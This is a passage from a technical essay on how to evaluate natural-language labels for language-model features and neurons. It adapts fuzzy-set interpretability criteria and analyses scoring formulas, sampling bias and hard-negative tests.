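Their main theorem needs outputs above 0 and no greater than 1, and an extension of it also allows 0. Features in language models don't stay in that range, because an activation has no fixed upper limit. The natural repair is to divide by the largest activation found. If $a_f(x)$ is the activation of feature $f$ on input $x$, and $D$ is the corpus searched, then

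$$A_f(x) = \frac{\max(0,\ a_f(x))}{M_f}, \qquad M_f = \max_{x \in D} a_f(x) .$$

Here $x$ is a token in its context. If a feature for going back has a maximum activation of 8, a token with activation 6 belongs to the set to degree 0.75. For a whole passage, one can take the highest degree among its tokens.

$M_f$ depends on the corpus as much as on the feature. If a longer search turns up a token with activation 16, every other membership halves. The token at 0.75 drops to 0.375, below the 0.5 that fuzzy designers usually require for coverage, even though neither the feature nor the label has changed. Researchers use cut-offs of this kind. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) tests labels for image neurons by counting the images that take a neuron above 80% of its maximum. It leaves out neurons whose maximum was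 zero, and the formula above must do the same to avoid dividing by zero.

One could replace the maximum with a high percentile of the positive activations and cap membership at 1, so that a single outlier matters less. Alternatively, one could use only the order of the activations. Giordano and Theseider Dupré also rank inputs by a unit's output and call the higher-ranked ones more typical, and this ranking does not depend on $M_f$. A criterion that needs only the order of activations is therefore safer than one that needs a threshold.

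Some neurons, including the gated ones in many current language models, can output positive or negative numbers, but membership in a fuzzy set can't be below zero. The formula therefore treats every negative activation as "not a member". This loses information, because a strongly negative activation pushes later layers in the opposite direction from a positive one, whereas a zero activation has no effect on them. It seems better to treat such a neuron as two fuzzy sets, one for each sign, each with its own maximum and label.

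### Where the analogy breaks

If the set labelled MEDIUM no longer matches what "medium" means, the designer of a fuzzy system can adjust the set. Someone labelling a learned feature can change only the label, because training has already fixed the feature. The constraints that guided the design of fuzzy sets therefore become tests for learned features, and some features, such as the neuron that responded to both cats and cars, fail whatever label they are given.

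It is debatable whether this is a defect in the feature. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the set of inputs that activates a neuron as a concept in its own right. On this account, a neuron is polysemantic only relative to the concepts people have words for. The paper also notes Cammarata's reading of the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of one shape that both share. A labeller does have more freedom than a designer, who needs a few short words that contrast with each other. The labeller can use any phrase in the language or decline to give a label, an option that is probably underused.

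The inputs are also the wrong kind of thing for several constraints. Alonso and colleagues assume that fuzzy sets lie on a closed interval of the real line, where 15 degrees is between 10 and 20. Nothing is between a contract and a recipe. It is tempting to borrow a notion of "between" from the model's internal vectors, but this makes convexity useless as a test. In an SAE that sets negative scores to zero (a ReLU SAE), feature $i$ is active on vector $h$ when

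$$w_i \cdot h + c_i > 0$$

for a fixed vector $w_i$ and number $c_i$. Zhang and colleagues point out that the region where this holds is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary, and half-spaces are convex. The fuzzy version of convexity follows just as easily: the score at any point on the line between two vectors lies between their scores, so membership there can't fall below the lower of the two. Every feature of this type passes, however many unrelated things activate it. Top-K SAEs, which keep only the $k$ highest scores for each token, can fail, but a failure there may only mean that other features scored higher.

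For text, the nearest equivalent of convexity is that all activating inputs should be instances of one concept. Continuity also needs a substitute, because there are no small steps between texts and adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. The idea of degree still applies, so a better example of the label should produce a higher activation.

Learned features are also far more numerous than fuzzy terms. A fuzzy variable has three to nine terms, while *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses an SAE with 34 million units, just under half of which seemed interpretable when the language model Claude did the interpreting. Three terms form only three pairs to keep distinct, but 34 million units form about 580 trillion, so a labeller can check distinguishability only among features that are already similar.

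I'd expect the numbers to get most of the attention, but there is a deeper difference.

LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH are competing terms for one variable, but feature labels don't compete in this way. A token can be in French, in a contract and at the start of a sentence, and activate a feature for each. A feature dictionary is therefore more like a million variables with one term each. Overlap between two features is a problem only when the labels give a reader no reason to expect it, or when the labels are so similar that nobody would notice if they were swapped.

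### The adapted criteria

| Fuzzy constraint | Criterion for a feature label | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Cointension | Agreement: the label covers nearly the same inputs as activate the feature | A scorer applies the label to unseen passages, including hard negatives |
| Normality | Prototype: a text written from the label activates the feature strongly | Write texts from the label alone and record their activations |
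| Continuity | Graded fit: texts that fit the label better activate the feature more | Compare ratings of fit with activations at every level |
| Convexity | One concept: the activating inputs are all of one kind, which the label names | Group activating passages by meaning and check the label against each group |
| Description length | Brevity: every part of the label earns its place | Delete parts of the label and score it again |
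| Distinguishability | The label separates its feature from others | A scorer uses the label to pick the feature out from similar ones |
| Coverage | At least one label describes each input, or each part of the model's activity, well | Measure the share of activity that well-labelled features account for, at a stated threshold |
| THEN part of a rule | Effects: the label's claim about the output is true | Intervene on the feature and compare the output with the claim |
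| Logical view | Equivalent wordings get equal scores | Reword the label without changing its meaning and score it again |

Agreement can reuse the arithmetic of overlapping sets. Let $L(x)$ be the degree to which the label, in its ordinary meaning, covers input $x$. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_x \min(L(x), A_f(x))}{\sum_x L(x)}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_x \min(L(x), A_f(x))}{\sum_x A_f(x)} .$$

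A feature might be fully active on 100 passages about going back and inactive elsewhere. If the label "retreating armies" fits 20 of those passages and nothing else, its precision is 1 but its recall is 0.2, so it is too narrow. If the label "movement" fits all 100 and 900 others, its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.1, so it is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses these two faults to test scoring methods. It starts with a concept that matches a neuron perfectly, lowers either recall or precision to 0.5, and checks whether the score drops.

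Designers of fuzzy systems had no practical way to measure $L$, so Mencar and colleagues tested logical laws instead. A language model can now judge whether "movement" covers each of thousands of passages, which makes it feasible to test cointension directly. The result is reliable only to the extent that the model applies the label as a person would.

Normality needed the most rethinking, because dividing by the maximum guarantees that some input in the corpus has membership 1. Every feature that ever activates is therefore normal, whatever its label. The test has to start from the label, which also helps catch coincidences in the corpus. For example, if every passage about going back happens to come from military history, "retreat" and "going back" cover the same passages, so comparing the sets can't show which label is right. Testing the feature on new sentences about returning a library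 book would distinguish them.

The logical view tests something different when applied to learned features. When Mencar and colleagues simplified a rule base and its performance changed, the fault was in the rule base. Rewording a label doesn't change the feature, so a changed score suggests a problem with the scorer or an ambiguity in one of the wordings. For example, "words for going back" and "words that express a return" should score about the same. If they don't, a small difference between the scores of two competing labels is not a good reason to prefer one.

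A fuzzy rule states a condition after IF and an effect after THEN, but most feature labels give only the condition. "Legal language", for example, describes when a feature is active but not what it does. A label that makes no claim about effects can't fail the criterion on effects, but nobody should use it to choose a feature for steering.

### What drops out

The limit on the number of terms does not carry over, because nobody memorises a dictionary of features, though it may still be sensible to limit how many labels an auditor sees at once. The requirement that memberships sum to 1 must also be dropped, since it assumes that the terms are alternatives to each other. The ordering of terms and the placing of prototypes on special values, such as the freezing point of water, do not carry over either, because they need a scale.

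Compactness, locality and the number of rules that fire together don't carry over, because they concern rules and a labelled dictionary has none. An SAE does keep few features active at once, but that comes from its training and has no bearing on the labels. Completeness would only repeat coverage. The preference for fuzzy outputs over single numbers doesn't apply either, because a verbal label doesn't give a falsely exact number.

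Inclusion is a harder case. Readers will assume that whatever activates a feature labelled "words beginning with st" also activates one labelled "words beginning with s", and Bodenhofer and Bauer would require the first feature's set to be included in the second's. Zhang and colleagues checked such pairs in 36 SAEs trained on the model Gemma-2-2B. For each group of tokens, they took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of the group. Of 58,104 nested pairs of groups, only 0.8% had features nested in the same way. In 39% both groups had the same feature, and in 29% the two features weren't nested at all.

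Part of the reason is feature absorption, in which a feature for a broad concept fails to activate on a narrower part of it that another feature covers. In one SAE, the feature for initial "s" missed 682 tokens that begin with that letter, and 306 of them activated a feature for the fragment "st". An accurate label can therefore violate the inclusion constraint, and it would be unfair to fail it for that. It is safer to drop the constraint and warn readers not to assume that the inclusion holds.

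### Concepts as plain sets

Zhang and colleagues' account is the closest to the fuzzy mapping, since they also compare a human set of inputs with a feature's set. They distinguish three strengths of match. A feature detects a concept if it activates on everything in the concept, and separates the concept if it also stays inactive on the rest of the data. Approximation extends the comparison to the whole space of possible internal vectors, including regions that contain no data yet. Detection means only that the label isn't too broad, so the cat-and-car neuron could detect cats perfectly even though "cats" is too narrow a label for it.

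Their geometry shows when a search for a better feature is hopeless. One ReLU feature can separate a concept $C$ from the remaining data $R$ if and only if

$$\text{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\text{Conv}(R)} = \varnothing ,$$

where Conv fills in all the points between members of a set and the bar adds the boundary. A concept that others surround fails the condition, because no single flat boundary can fence it off. Several features together may still manage it. In a synthetic example with a surrounded concept, the best single feature reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.405, and requiring seven features to be active at once raised it to 0.887. Some words may therefore be faithful labels for a group of features and for none of its members. The fuzzy constraints on single sets give no hint of this.

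Agreement on familiar data also isn't enough to show that a label approximates a feature well. In the Gemma experiments, a rule describing the feature for the letter "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary. The feature also activated on tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to track letters near the start of a token.

Plain sets treat any activation above zero as full membership, so they can't distinguish a label that fits only the strongest tenth of activations from one that fits a random tenth. They also ignore wording, so two phrases that cover the same inputs count as the same concept, even if one is three words long and the other thirty. The fuzzy criteria for graded fit, prototypes and brevity address these gaps.

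### Explanatory virtues

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on the philosophy of science for their Explanatory Virtues Framework, a set of properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The framework is meant for choosing between two competing explanations of a network. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important properties. They use the framework to rate whole methods, including SAEs, so applying it to single labels would extend their use of it.

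Fruitfulness is the probability an explanation assigns to data that were unavailable when someone devised the explanation. For a label, that means predicting activations on unseen passages. Their rubric reserves its top mark for methods that also use adversarially chosen tests, which is a good argument for hard negatives. Their precision criterion, which is unrelated to the precision defined above, rewards predictions that rule a lot out, so the label "various words in context" would score badly on it.

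Hard-to-varyness adds something the fuzzy constraints don't have. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small edit improves

$$\log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E) ,$$

where Acc is the probability $E$ gives to the observed data and $k$ measures its complexity. Suppose adding "especially in military history" to a label costs 20 bits of complexity and improves the log-probability of the activations by 5 bits. The addition should go. Fuzzy designers limit length by what people can remember, which is a fact about readers, whereas this rule asks whether the extra words pay for themselves in prediction. A good label should probably satisfy both.

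Rewording a label without changing its meaning should not change its score, but changing its meaning should usually lower the score. If "going back" and "movement" score equally well for the same feature, the score is not sensitive to the label's meaning.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter causal standard, under which a valid mechanistic explanation traces a causal chain through the network. They wonder whether cataloguing features is much different from naming the beetles in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact. That seems a fair objection to treating labels as explanations. Every label in a feature dictionary could meet all nine criteria in the table, and we still wouldn't know how the model combines the features.

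Their framework is less useful for judging how readers will understand labels. None of its virtues covers whether a person will take the words in the intended sense or could tell two similar labels apart. The fuzzy tradition is built around that reader. Its constraints on groups of terms also show that broad labels leave less of the model undescribed but are harder to tell apart, a conflict that can't be seen by scoring each label separately.

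The fuzzy constraints are weakest on sampling because their designers could calculate membership at every temperature and never needed to sample. A labeller sees only a sample of texts. If a feature activates on one token in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 tokens will miss it about 90% of the time. Testers therefore often mix active and inactive examples in equal numbers, which can greatly overstate a label's precision. A label that covers every active token and 1% of the inactive ones has a precision of 99% in the balanced sample but about 1% in the corpus.

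The evidence for the fuzzy constraints is also thin. Bodenhofer and Bauer complained that most work on interpretability rested on "rather heuristic assumptions" about the shape and overlap of sets. Pontoizeau and colleagues' user study tested people reading fuzzy rules. Someone would have to repeat it with auditors reading feature labels to find out which of the adapted criteria matter to auditors.

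## Agreement: does the label pick out the inputs that activate the feature?

Most scores for feature labels test agreement by having a scorer predict activations from the label. They differ in what the scorer predicts, which passages it sees, and how its answers are combined into one number. The last two matter more than one might expect. For example, under one common formula, a label that covers a hundred times too much text still scores 0.95 out of 1.

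### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced simulation scoring at OpenAI. GPT-4 wrote labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. GPT-4 then read each label and predicted the neuron's activation on every token of some test passages. If $a_t$ is the true activation on token $t$, $s_t$ is the prediction, and bars stand for averages, the simulation score is the correlation

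$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}} .$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and a score near 0 means they have no linear relation. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score, so a scorer that predicts half of every activation still gets 1.

The labelling method *SAGE* (2025) uses a finer version of the prediction. The scorer rates each token from 0 to 10, and the method takes the average of those numbers weighted by the probability the scorer gives to each:

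$$s_t = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k\, p_t(k) .$$

A scorer that assigns equal probability to 0 and 8 therefore predicts 4. The test passages cover high, medium and low activations and exclude any passages given to the explainer.

Simulation is expensive because the scorer must produce a number for every token. Detection and fuzzing are two of the five cheaper scores that Paulo and colleagues introduced. Detection is the yes-or-no test from their pipeline, in which the scorer predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens highlighted, and the scorer decides whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. (The name has nothing to do with fuzzy sets.) If $y_i$ is the right answer for passage $i$ and $\hat y_i$ is the scorer's answer, the simplest score for either test is the share of right answers among $m$ passages:

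$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i] .$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of two accuracies, one for the passages where the right answer is yes and one for those where it is no. When the test contains equal numbers of both, balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

Fuzzing can catch errors that detection misses. Suppose the feature for going back is labeled "military writing". If most of the activating passages in the test describe retreating armies, the label does well at detection. But it gives the scorer no reason to choose "retreat" over "river" in "forced to retreat across the river", so it should do badly at fuzzing. Unlike simulation, neither test accounts for how strongly the feature activates.

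### Precision and recall

Let $A$ be the set of inputs that activate the feature and $L$ the set of inputs that match the label. If activating and matching are yes-or-no questions, the graded definitions of precision and recall from the previous section become

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|L|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|A|} .$$

Precision is thus the share of label-matching inputs that activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating inputs that match the label. Two common scores combine them. Intersection over union (IoU) is the Jaccard index that fuzzy designers use to compare two sets, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

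$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|A \cup L|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap L|}{|A| + |L|} = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1+\text{IoU}} .$$

Since F1 rises whenever IoU rises, the two always rank labels in the same order.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, illustrates these scores with an imaginary neuron that activates only on pets. The dataset has six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates on the dogs and the cat.

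| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall alone can't distinguish "pet" from the broader "animal", and precision alone can't distinguish it from the narrower "cat". IoU gives its top score only to the right label, but it doesn't show whether a wrong label is too broad or too narrow. Low recall matters more to an auditor who uses the label to find every text that activates the feature, while low precision matters more to one who uses it to interpret a single warning. It therefore seems best to report precision and recall alongside any combined score.

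Some papers swap the meanings of precision and recall. Oikarinen and colleagues trace the confusion to two ways of describing the task. The definitions above treat the feature's activations as the truth, because the label is used to predict them. If the feature is instead used to detect the concept, the label is the truth, and precision and recall trade places. In a well-known 2015 human study of image neurons, Zhou and co-authors report as precision what this section calls recall. A reader who missed the switch would take the scores for "animal" as a sign that the label is too narrow.

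"Sensitivity" can be misread in the same way, because statisticians often use it to mean recall. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) uses it to mean how reliably a feature activates on texts similar to those already known to activate it, which is closer to precision as defined here. Checking what the formula divides by is safer than relying on the metric's name.

### Which scores notice a wrong label

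The pets example needs only two lists, one of the neuron's activation on each picture and one of how well the label fits each picture. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng show that 19 existing evaluation methods, for images and for text, reduce to a calculation on two such lists, a common form they call NeuronEval. The methods differ in the formula, the source of the judgements about fit (such as people, an annotated dataset or a model), the unit (a token, a pixel or a whole input), and the dataset.

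By this standard, a popular kind of human evaluation is very weak. Researchers show people the pictures that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label fits them. This measures only recall, so "animal" would pass easily. The method is popular because it requires fewer judgements. Measuring recall requires them only for inputs that activate the neuron, whereas measuring precision requires them for many other inputs, most of which don't contain the concept. As of 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no study with human raters that used a formula able to detect both poor recall and poor precision.

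To find out which formulas can, they ran the two tests from the previous section, which damage a correct label and check whether its score drops. The missing-labels test removes each of the label's matches with probability one half, and the extra-labels test adds matches at random until the label covers about twice as many inputs. A formula passed only if the score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of real neurons and over 90% of simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

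A further experiment used neurons whose function is known, mostly from the last layer of a classifier, where training assigns each neuron a class. The researchers scored every pairing of a neuron with a label from a list and checked whether the correct pairings scored highest. A result of 1 means every correct pairing outscored every wrong one, and guessing gives about 0. The table lists 10 of the 18 scoring formulas they tried.

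| Formula | Missing labels: score falls | Extra labels: score falls | Known functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
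| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

Only the first five pass both damage tests. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, uses graded judgements of how well each input fits the label. It computes precision and recall at each cut-off for counting an input as a match, then summarises the resulting curve. Precision's 45.7% is close to chance because removing matches at random leaves precision the same on average, so the score is about as likely to rise as to fall.

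Errors in real labels may not be random. For example, "animal" adds bears and monkeys to "pet", not a random collection of objects. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on an image classifier, using real broader and narrower categories from the dictionary WordNet. The five formulas passed again. Balanced accuracy detected 65% of the broader categories, compared with none of the random ones in the earlier tests, but it still failed.

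Cosine similarity has a weakness that these tests don't show. It compares the two lists without first subtracting their averages, so it depends on the neuron's average activation. In one model, adding 1 to every activation reduced the cosine score's success at picking correct labels almost to zero but left correlation unchanged. Later layers can compensate for a constant shift like this, so a label's score shouldn't depend on it. Correlation is therefore the better choice for neurons, whose average activation can be far from zero.

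The results for known functions are less decisive than the ranking suggests. F1 beats precision by only 0.01, even though precision fails a test that F1 passes. Perhaps most wrong labels in the lists are entirely wrong, and precision handles those well enough. The researchers also warn that neurons in the last layer may behave differently from those in the middle of a network. The damage tests are stronger evidence because simple algebra confirms their results for several of the formulas.

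### Why rare features hide broad labels

Whether a formula detects an overly broad label can depend on how often the feature is active. For neurons that activate on more than a tenth of inputs, every formula except recall detects a label that covers twice as many inputs as it should. Features in sparse autoencoders are usually active far less often. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features, of which fewer than 60 are active on any token, the average feature is active on less than one token in 2,000.

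Suppose a feature is active on 1 text in 1,000. In a corpus of a million texts, that makes 1,000 activating texts. A label twice too broad matches all of these and another 1,000 that do not activate the feature. The label is right about every activating text and about 998,000 of the 999,000 others, so

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac12\left(\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000} + \frac{998{,}000}{999{,}000}\right) \approx 0.9995, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{1{,}000}{2{,}000} = 0.5 .$$

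Half of the texts the label covers don't activate the feature, yet its balanced accuracy is within 0.001 of a perfect score. There are many of these extra texts compared with the activating ones, but balanced accuracy counts them as a fraction of all the non-activating texts in the corpus, and that fraction is very small. Broadening the label further barely lowers the score.

| Texts the label matches | Balanced accuracy | Correlation | IoU |
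|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (exactly right) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 0.9995 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.9955 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.9505 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

A label in the last row describes a tenth of all text and would be nearly useless to an auditor, even though its detection score of 0.95 looks excellent.

Even a good formula can give a misleading score if the sample is bad. Many simulation scores use top-and-random sampling, in which half the test passages are the feature's strongest examples and half are drawn at random from the corpus. This saves money but, like the balanced samples in the previous section, it hides false matches and so moves the score towards recall. Correlation passes both damage tests when every input is equally likely to enter the sample, but it fails the extra-labels test on a sample of 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. For a simulated neuron active on 1 input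 in 1,000, the top-and-random score fell in only 2.7% of trials when the label doubled in breadth. This is close to the expected rate, because the extra matches make up about 1 input in 1,000, which gives 25 random inputs about a 2.5% chance of including at least one.

Oikarinen and colleagues note that a correction for the uneven sampling can remove the bias. The tester estimates recall $r$ from the activating passages and the false-alarm rate $f$, the share of inactive passages that match the label, from the inactive ones. If a share $\gamma$ of the whole corpus activates the feature, then

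$$\text{precision} = \frac{\gamma r}{\gamma r + (1-\gamma) f} .$$

With $\gamma = 0.001$, $r = 1$ and $f = 0.001$, this gives the right answer, 0.5. But $f$ is hard to estimate. A tester who checks 100 random inactive passages will usually find no false alarms and conclude that precision is 1. At the 95% confidence level, though, finding none in 100 is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 3%, which would make precision about 0.03. The correction removes the bias, but a sample this small is still too imprecise. To expect even ten false alarms at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the tester would need 10,000 inactive passages.

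Sampling texts that match the label takes much less work. If a tester collects 100 such texts from anywhere in the corpus and runs the model on them, a label twice as broad as it should be will include about 50 that don't activate the feature. The result needs no correction, because precision is the share of label-matching texts that activate the feature. Finding the texts still takes some work, but a keyword search or a simple classifier can propose candidates for a stronger model to confirm, provided the search doesn't favour one kind of match.

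### High scores on GPT-2 neurons

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took roughly this approach in the first large check on simulation scores, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They examined labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, drawing 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the whole set.

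For precision, they asked GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and to write a sentence around each, then checked whether the neuron activated on them. For recall, they searched a large corpus for token sequences that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fit the label. They also inspected the test sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

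Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. So about a third of the words that fitted a label failed to activate its neuron, and half of the activating sequences didn't fit the label. The labels weren't worthless, since labels paired with random neurons scored an F1 of 0. But these were supposed to be the best of 300,000, and Huang and colleagues thought it would be risky to rely on them. (They also intervened on the neurons, which is a matter for the section on effects.)

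A label can be nearly right and still mislead. One neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on days that followed the word "on". The label was too narrow, because the neuron also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on", and too broad, because the neuron tended to miss days without "on" before them. Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, had higher precision than the rest (0.78 against 0.62).

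The scores of 0.8 and the F1 of 0.56 don't contradict each other, as Huang and colleagues explain with an invented case. A neuron activates only on "2000", but its label is "years 2000 and 2001". The simulation score came from ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five from the corpus at random. The five strongest all contain "2000", as the label predicts. The error can show up only if one of the five random passages happens to contain "2001". If a share $q$ of the corpus does, the chance of this is

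$$1 - (1-q)^5 \approx 5q .$$

If 1 passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, the test misses the error about 99.5% of the time, and the label can get a perfect score. A test that draws examples from the label's meaning would use "2000" and "2001" equally often and give a precision of 0.5.

That figure depends on giving the two years equal weight. If "2000" occurs three times as often as "2001" in the corpus, 75% of label-matching text activates the neuron. The 0.64 is likewise an average over words that GPT-3.5 generated, which may not be the words that occur most often. Any activation above zero counted as active, so a label that describes only strong activations loses recall. A higher threshold might have raised its recall.

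Huang and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and simulation score. All 300 neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a measure usually predicts little within such a narrow range. The result shows that labels scoring 0.95 were no more likely to have a high F1 than labels scoring 0.85, but it can't be used to compare labels scoring 0.9 with labels scoring 0.1.

The numbers are dated, since both GPT-2 XL and the GPT-4 of 2023 are far behind current models. But the problem with the sample doesn't depend on the quality of the explainer, and scoring a better one on ten such passages could hide the same error. OpenAI acknowledged a related limit from the start. In the company's summary of the work, published under the same title, Leike, Wu and colleagues wrote that even high-scoring labels might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe a correlation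 and not a mechanism.

### Hard negatives

If random passages almost never expose a label that is too broad, the tester needs hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. For the neuron labelled "years 2000 and 2001", sentences about 2001 would be ideal, and sentences about unrelated topics such as pizza would be of little use.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, built such a test for SAE features. Their method uses similarity to find sentences that are close to the positive cases and should falsify a label if it is too broad. A label can succeed against easy negatives by naming the general topic, but against close ones it must state what distinguishes the activating sentences. Using this stricter evaluation, they found that existing labelling methods tend to produce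 overly broad labels and to overlook features that respond to several concepts. They also proposed writing labels as a set of separate components and revising them through a branching search, and reported that both changes improved label quality.

In 2024, the research group EleutherAI similarly observed that scores based on random counterexamples favour recall and measure precision poorly, and that this gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become sparser and more specific. Its remedy was to draw negatives from the contexts of features whose dictionary directions are close to that of the feature under test. This also tests whether a label distinguishes its feature from similar ones, a requirement discussed in the section on distinguishability.

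Texts written from the label, as in the prototype test, also provide difficult cases, but mostly for precision. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of labels that fail this way, both from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. A feature specific to the programming language Dart had a label about web development instructions, and texts written from that label did not activate it. Another feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs", although it activated on the word "Hates" in film titles. That label covers every activating case, so its recall would be perfect, but it also covers a huge number of other cases. The paper uses both examples to promote a competing method, so they don't show how common such errors are in the catalogue.

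Sentences written from a label can't reveal what the label leaves out. For example, EleutherAI describes a feature for the word "stop" where the generator might write only sentences with "don't" and never test the feature after "won't". Oikarinen and colleagues point out that testers often compare generated sentences with a pool of ordinary text and count all of the pool as not matching the label, although some of it does. They recommend using generated text to measure precision and real activating text to measure recall, as Huang and colleagues did, or having a model judge how well every passage fits the label, regardless of where it came from.

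Claims about abstract features need this kind of testing most, because many superficial patterns accompany an abstract one. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, studied features selected for being more active on reasoning than on other text. They inserted tokens into texts to test whether a few words typical of reasoning were enough to activate a feature, and had a language model search for counterexamples. A feature that tracks reasoning should stay inactive on ordinary prose that contains such words, and should stay active on paraphrased reasoning. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, describes variants of strongly activating reasoning texts that suppress the feature, and concludes that SAEs can favour simple patterns that merely accompany reasoning.

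A label that wrongly matches 25 of 50 hard negatives may still have high precision in ordinary text, because the tester chose those 50 for their difficulty. The failure rate on hard negatives shows that the label has a fault and what kind, while a sample of label-matching texts shows how much the fault matters in the corpus. A reader needs both results separately, because a combined score would depend on how many difficult cases the tester happened to find. Success on hard negatives is also weak evidence if the search for them was poor. A method that looks for similar wording may never find a passage that shares the feature's cause but none of its vocabulary.

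The choice of corpus also matters. Bolukbasi and co-authors found in 2021 that neurons in the language model BERT could seem to represent one concept on one dataset and a different one on another. Oikarinen and colleagues think this happens partly because researchers look only at the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, which again measures only recall. Even so, a label tested on news articles should be tested again on computer code before anyone relies on it to interpret code.

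### When the label itself is vague

These calculations assume that each input either matches the label or doesn't, but labels are often too vague to settle this. Huang and colleagues had to decide whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003, and chose to include them. Over 30% of the labels in the GPT-2 XL collection contain the words "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover pizza ingredients, all Italian food, or both. A reader also can't tell whether the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" predicts activation on a question mark. The objection is that if $L$ has no definite boundary, precision and recall have no definite values, and comparing labels to two decimal places is false exactness.

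The fuzzy tradition offers a partial answer because it lets a passage fit a label to a degree. Suppose 100 passages mention pizza and all raters agree that they fit the label, while another 100 mention pasta and half the raters think each one fits. The feature is fully active on the pizza passages and inactive on the rest. If each pasta passage counts as half a match, the label covers $100 + 50 = 150$ passages, so its precision is $100/150 = 0.67$. Suppose instead that the tester rounds, counting a passage as a full match when at least half the raters say it fits and as no match otherwise. Precision is then $100/200 = 0.5$, but it jumps to 1 if agreement on pasta slips from 50% to 49%. The graded value moves only from 0.67 to 0.671. Much of the apparent arbitrariness therefore comes from the rounding, and NeuronEval can use graded judgements without rounding them, in formulas such as correlation.

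Grading works less well when a label is ambiguous instead of vague. If half the raters take "specifically periods" to exclude question marks and the other half take it to include them, the average fit of 0.5 for a question mark matches neither reading. Scoring each reading separately is better. If a feature is active only on full stops, and full stops end 900 of every 1,000 sentences in the corpus, the narrow reading has a precision of 1 and the wide one 0.9, so the ambiguity hardly matters and the tester can report the range. For the label "pizza and related food items", if the feature is active only on pizza and related food is mentioned five times as often as pizza, the two readings have precisions of 1 and 0.17, so a single score means little until someone rewrites the label.

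Huang and colleagues go further and suggest that an existing formal language, such as a programming language, may be a better medium for explanations because its expressions have exact meanings. This is plausible for features that respond to form. A short program can recognise a day of the week after "on", and Huang and colleagues used programs to check labels about spelling. It is much less plausible for the feature for going back, which covers "retreat", "circle back" and "regression". A program that recognised all of these would either be a long list of words or contain a language model, and in the second case the meaning of the label would be hidden inside the model.

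Vagueness also can't explain most of the disagreement they found, because they had already removed the ambiguous sentences from their tests. It does limit how finely one can rank good labels. If two careful people disagree about the fit of one passage in twenty, a gap of 0.02 between two labels' scores probably isn't worth acting on. To check the language model used as the scorer, people can judge a few hundred of the test passages. The model should disagree with them no more often than they disagree with each other.

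## Prototypes and degrees: does the label hold at every activation level?

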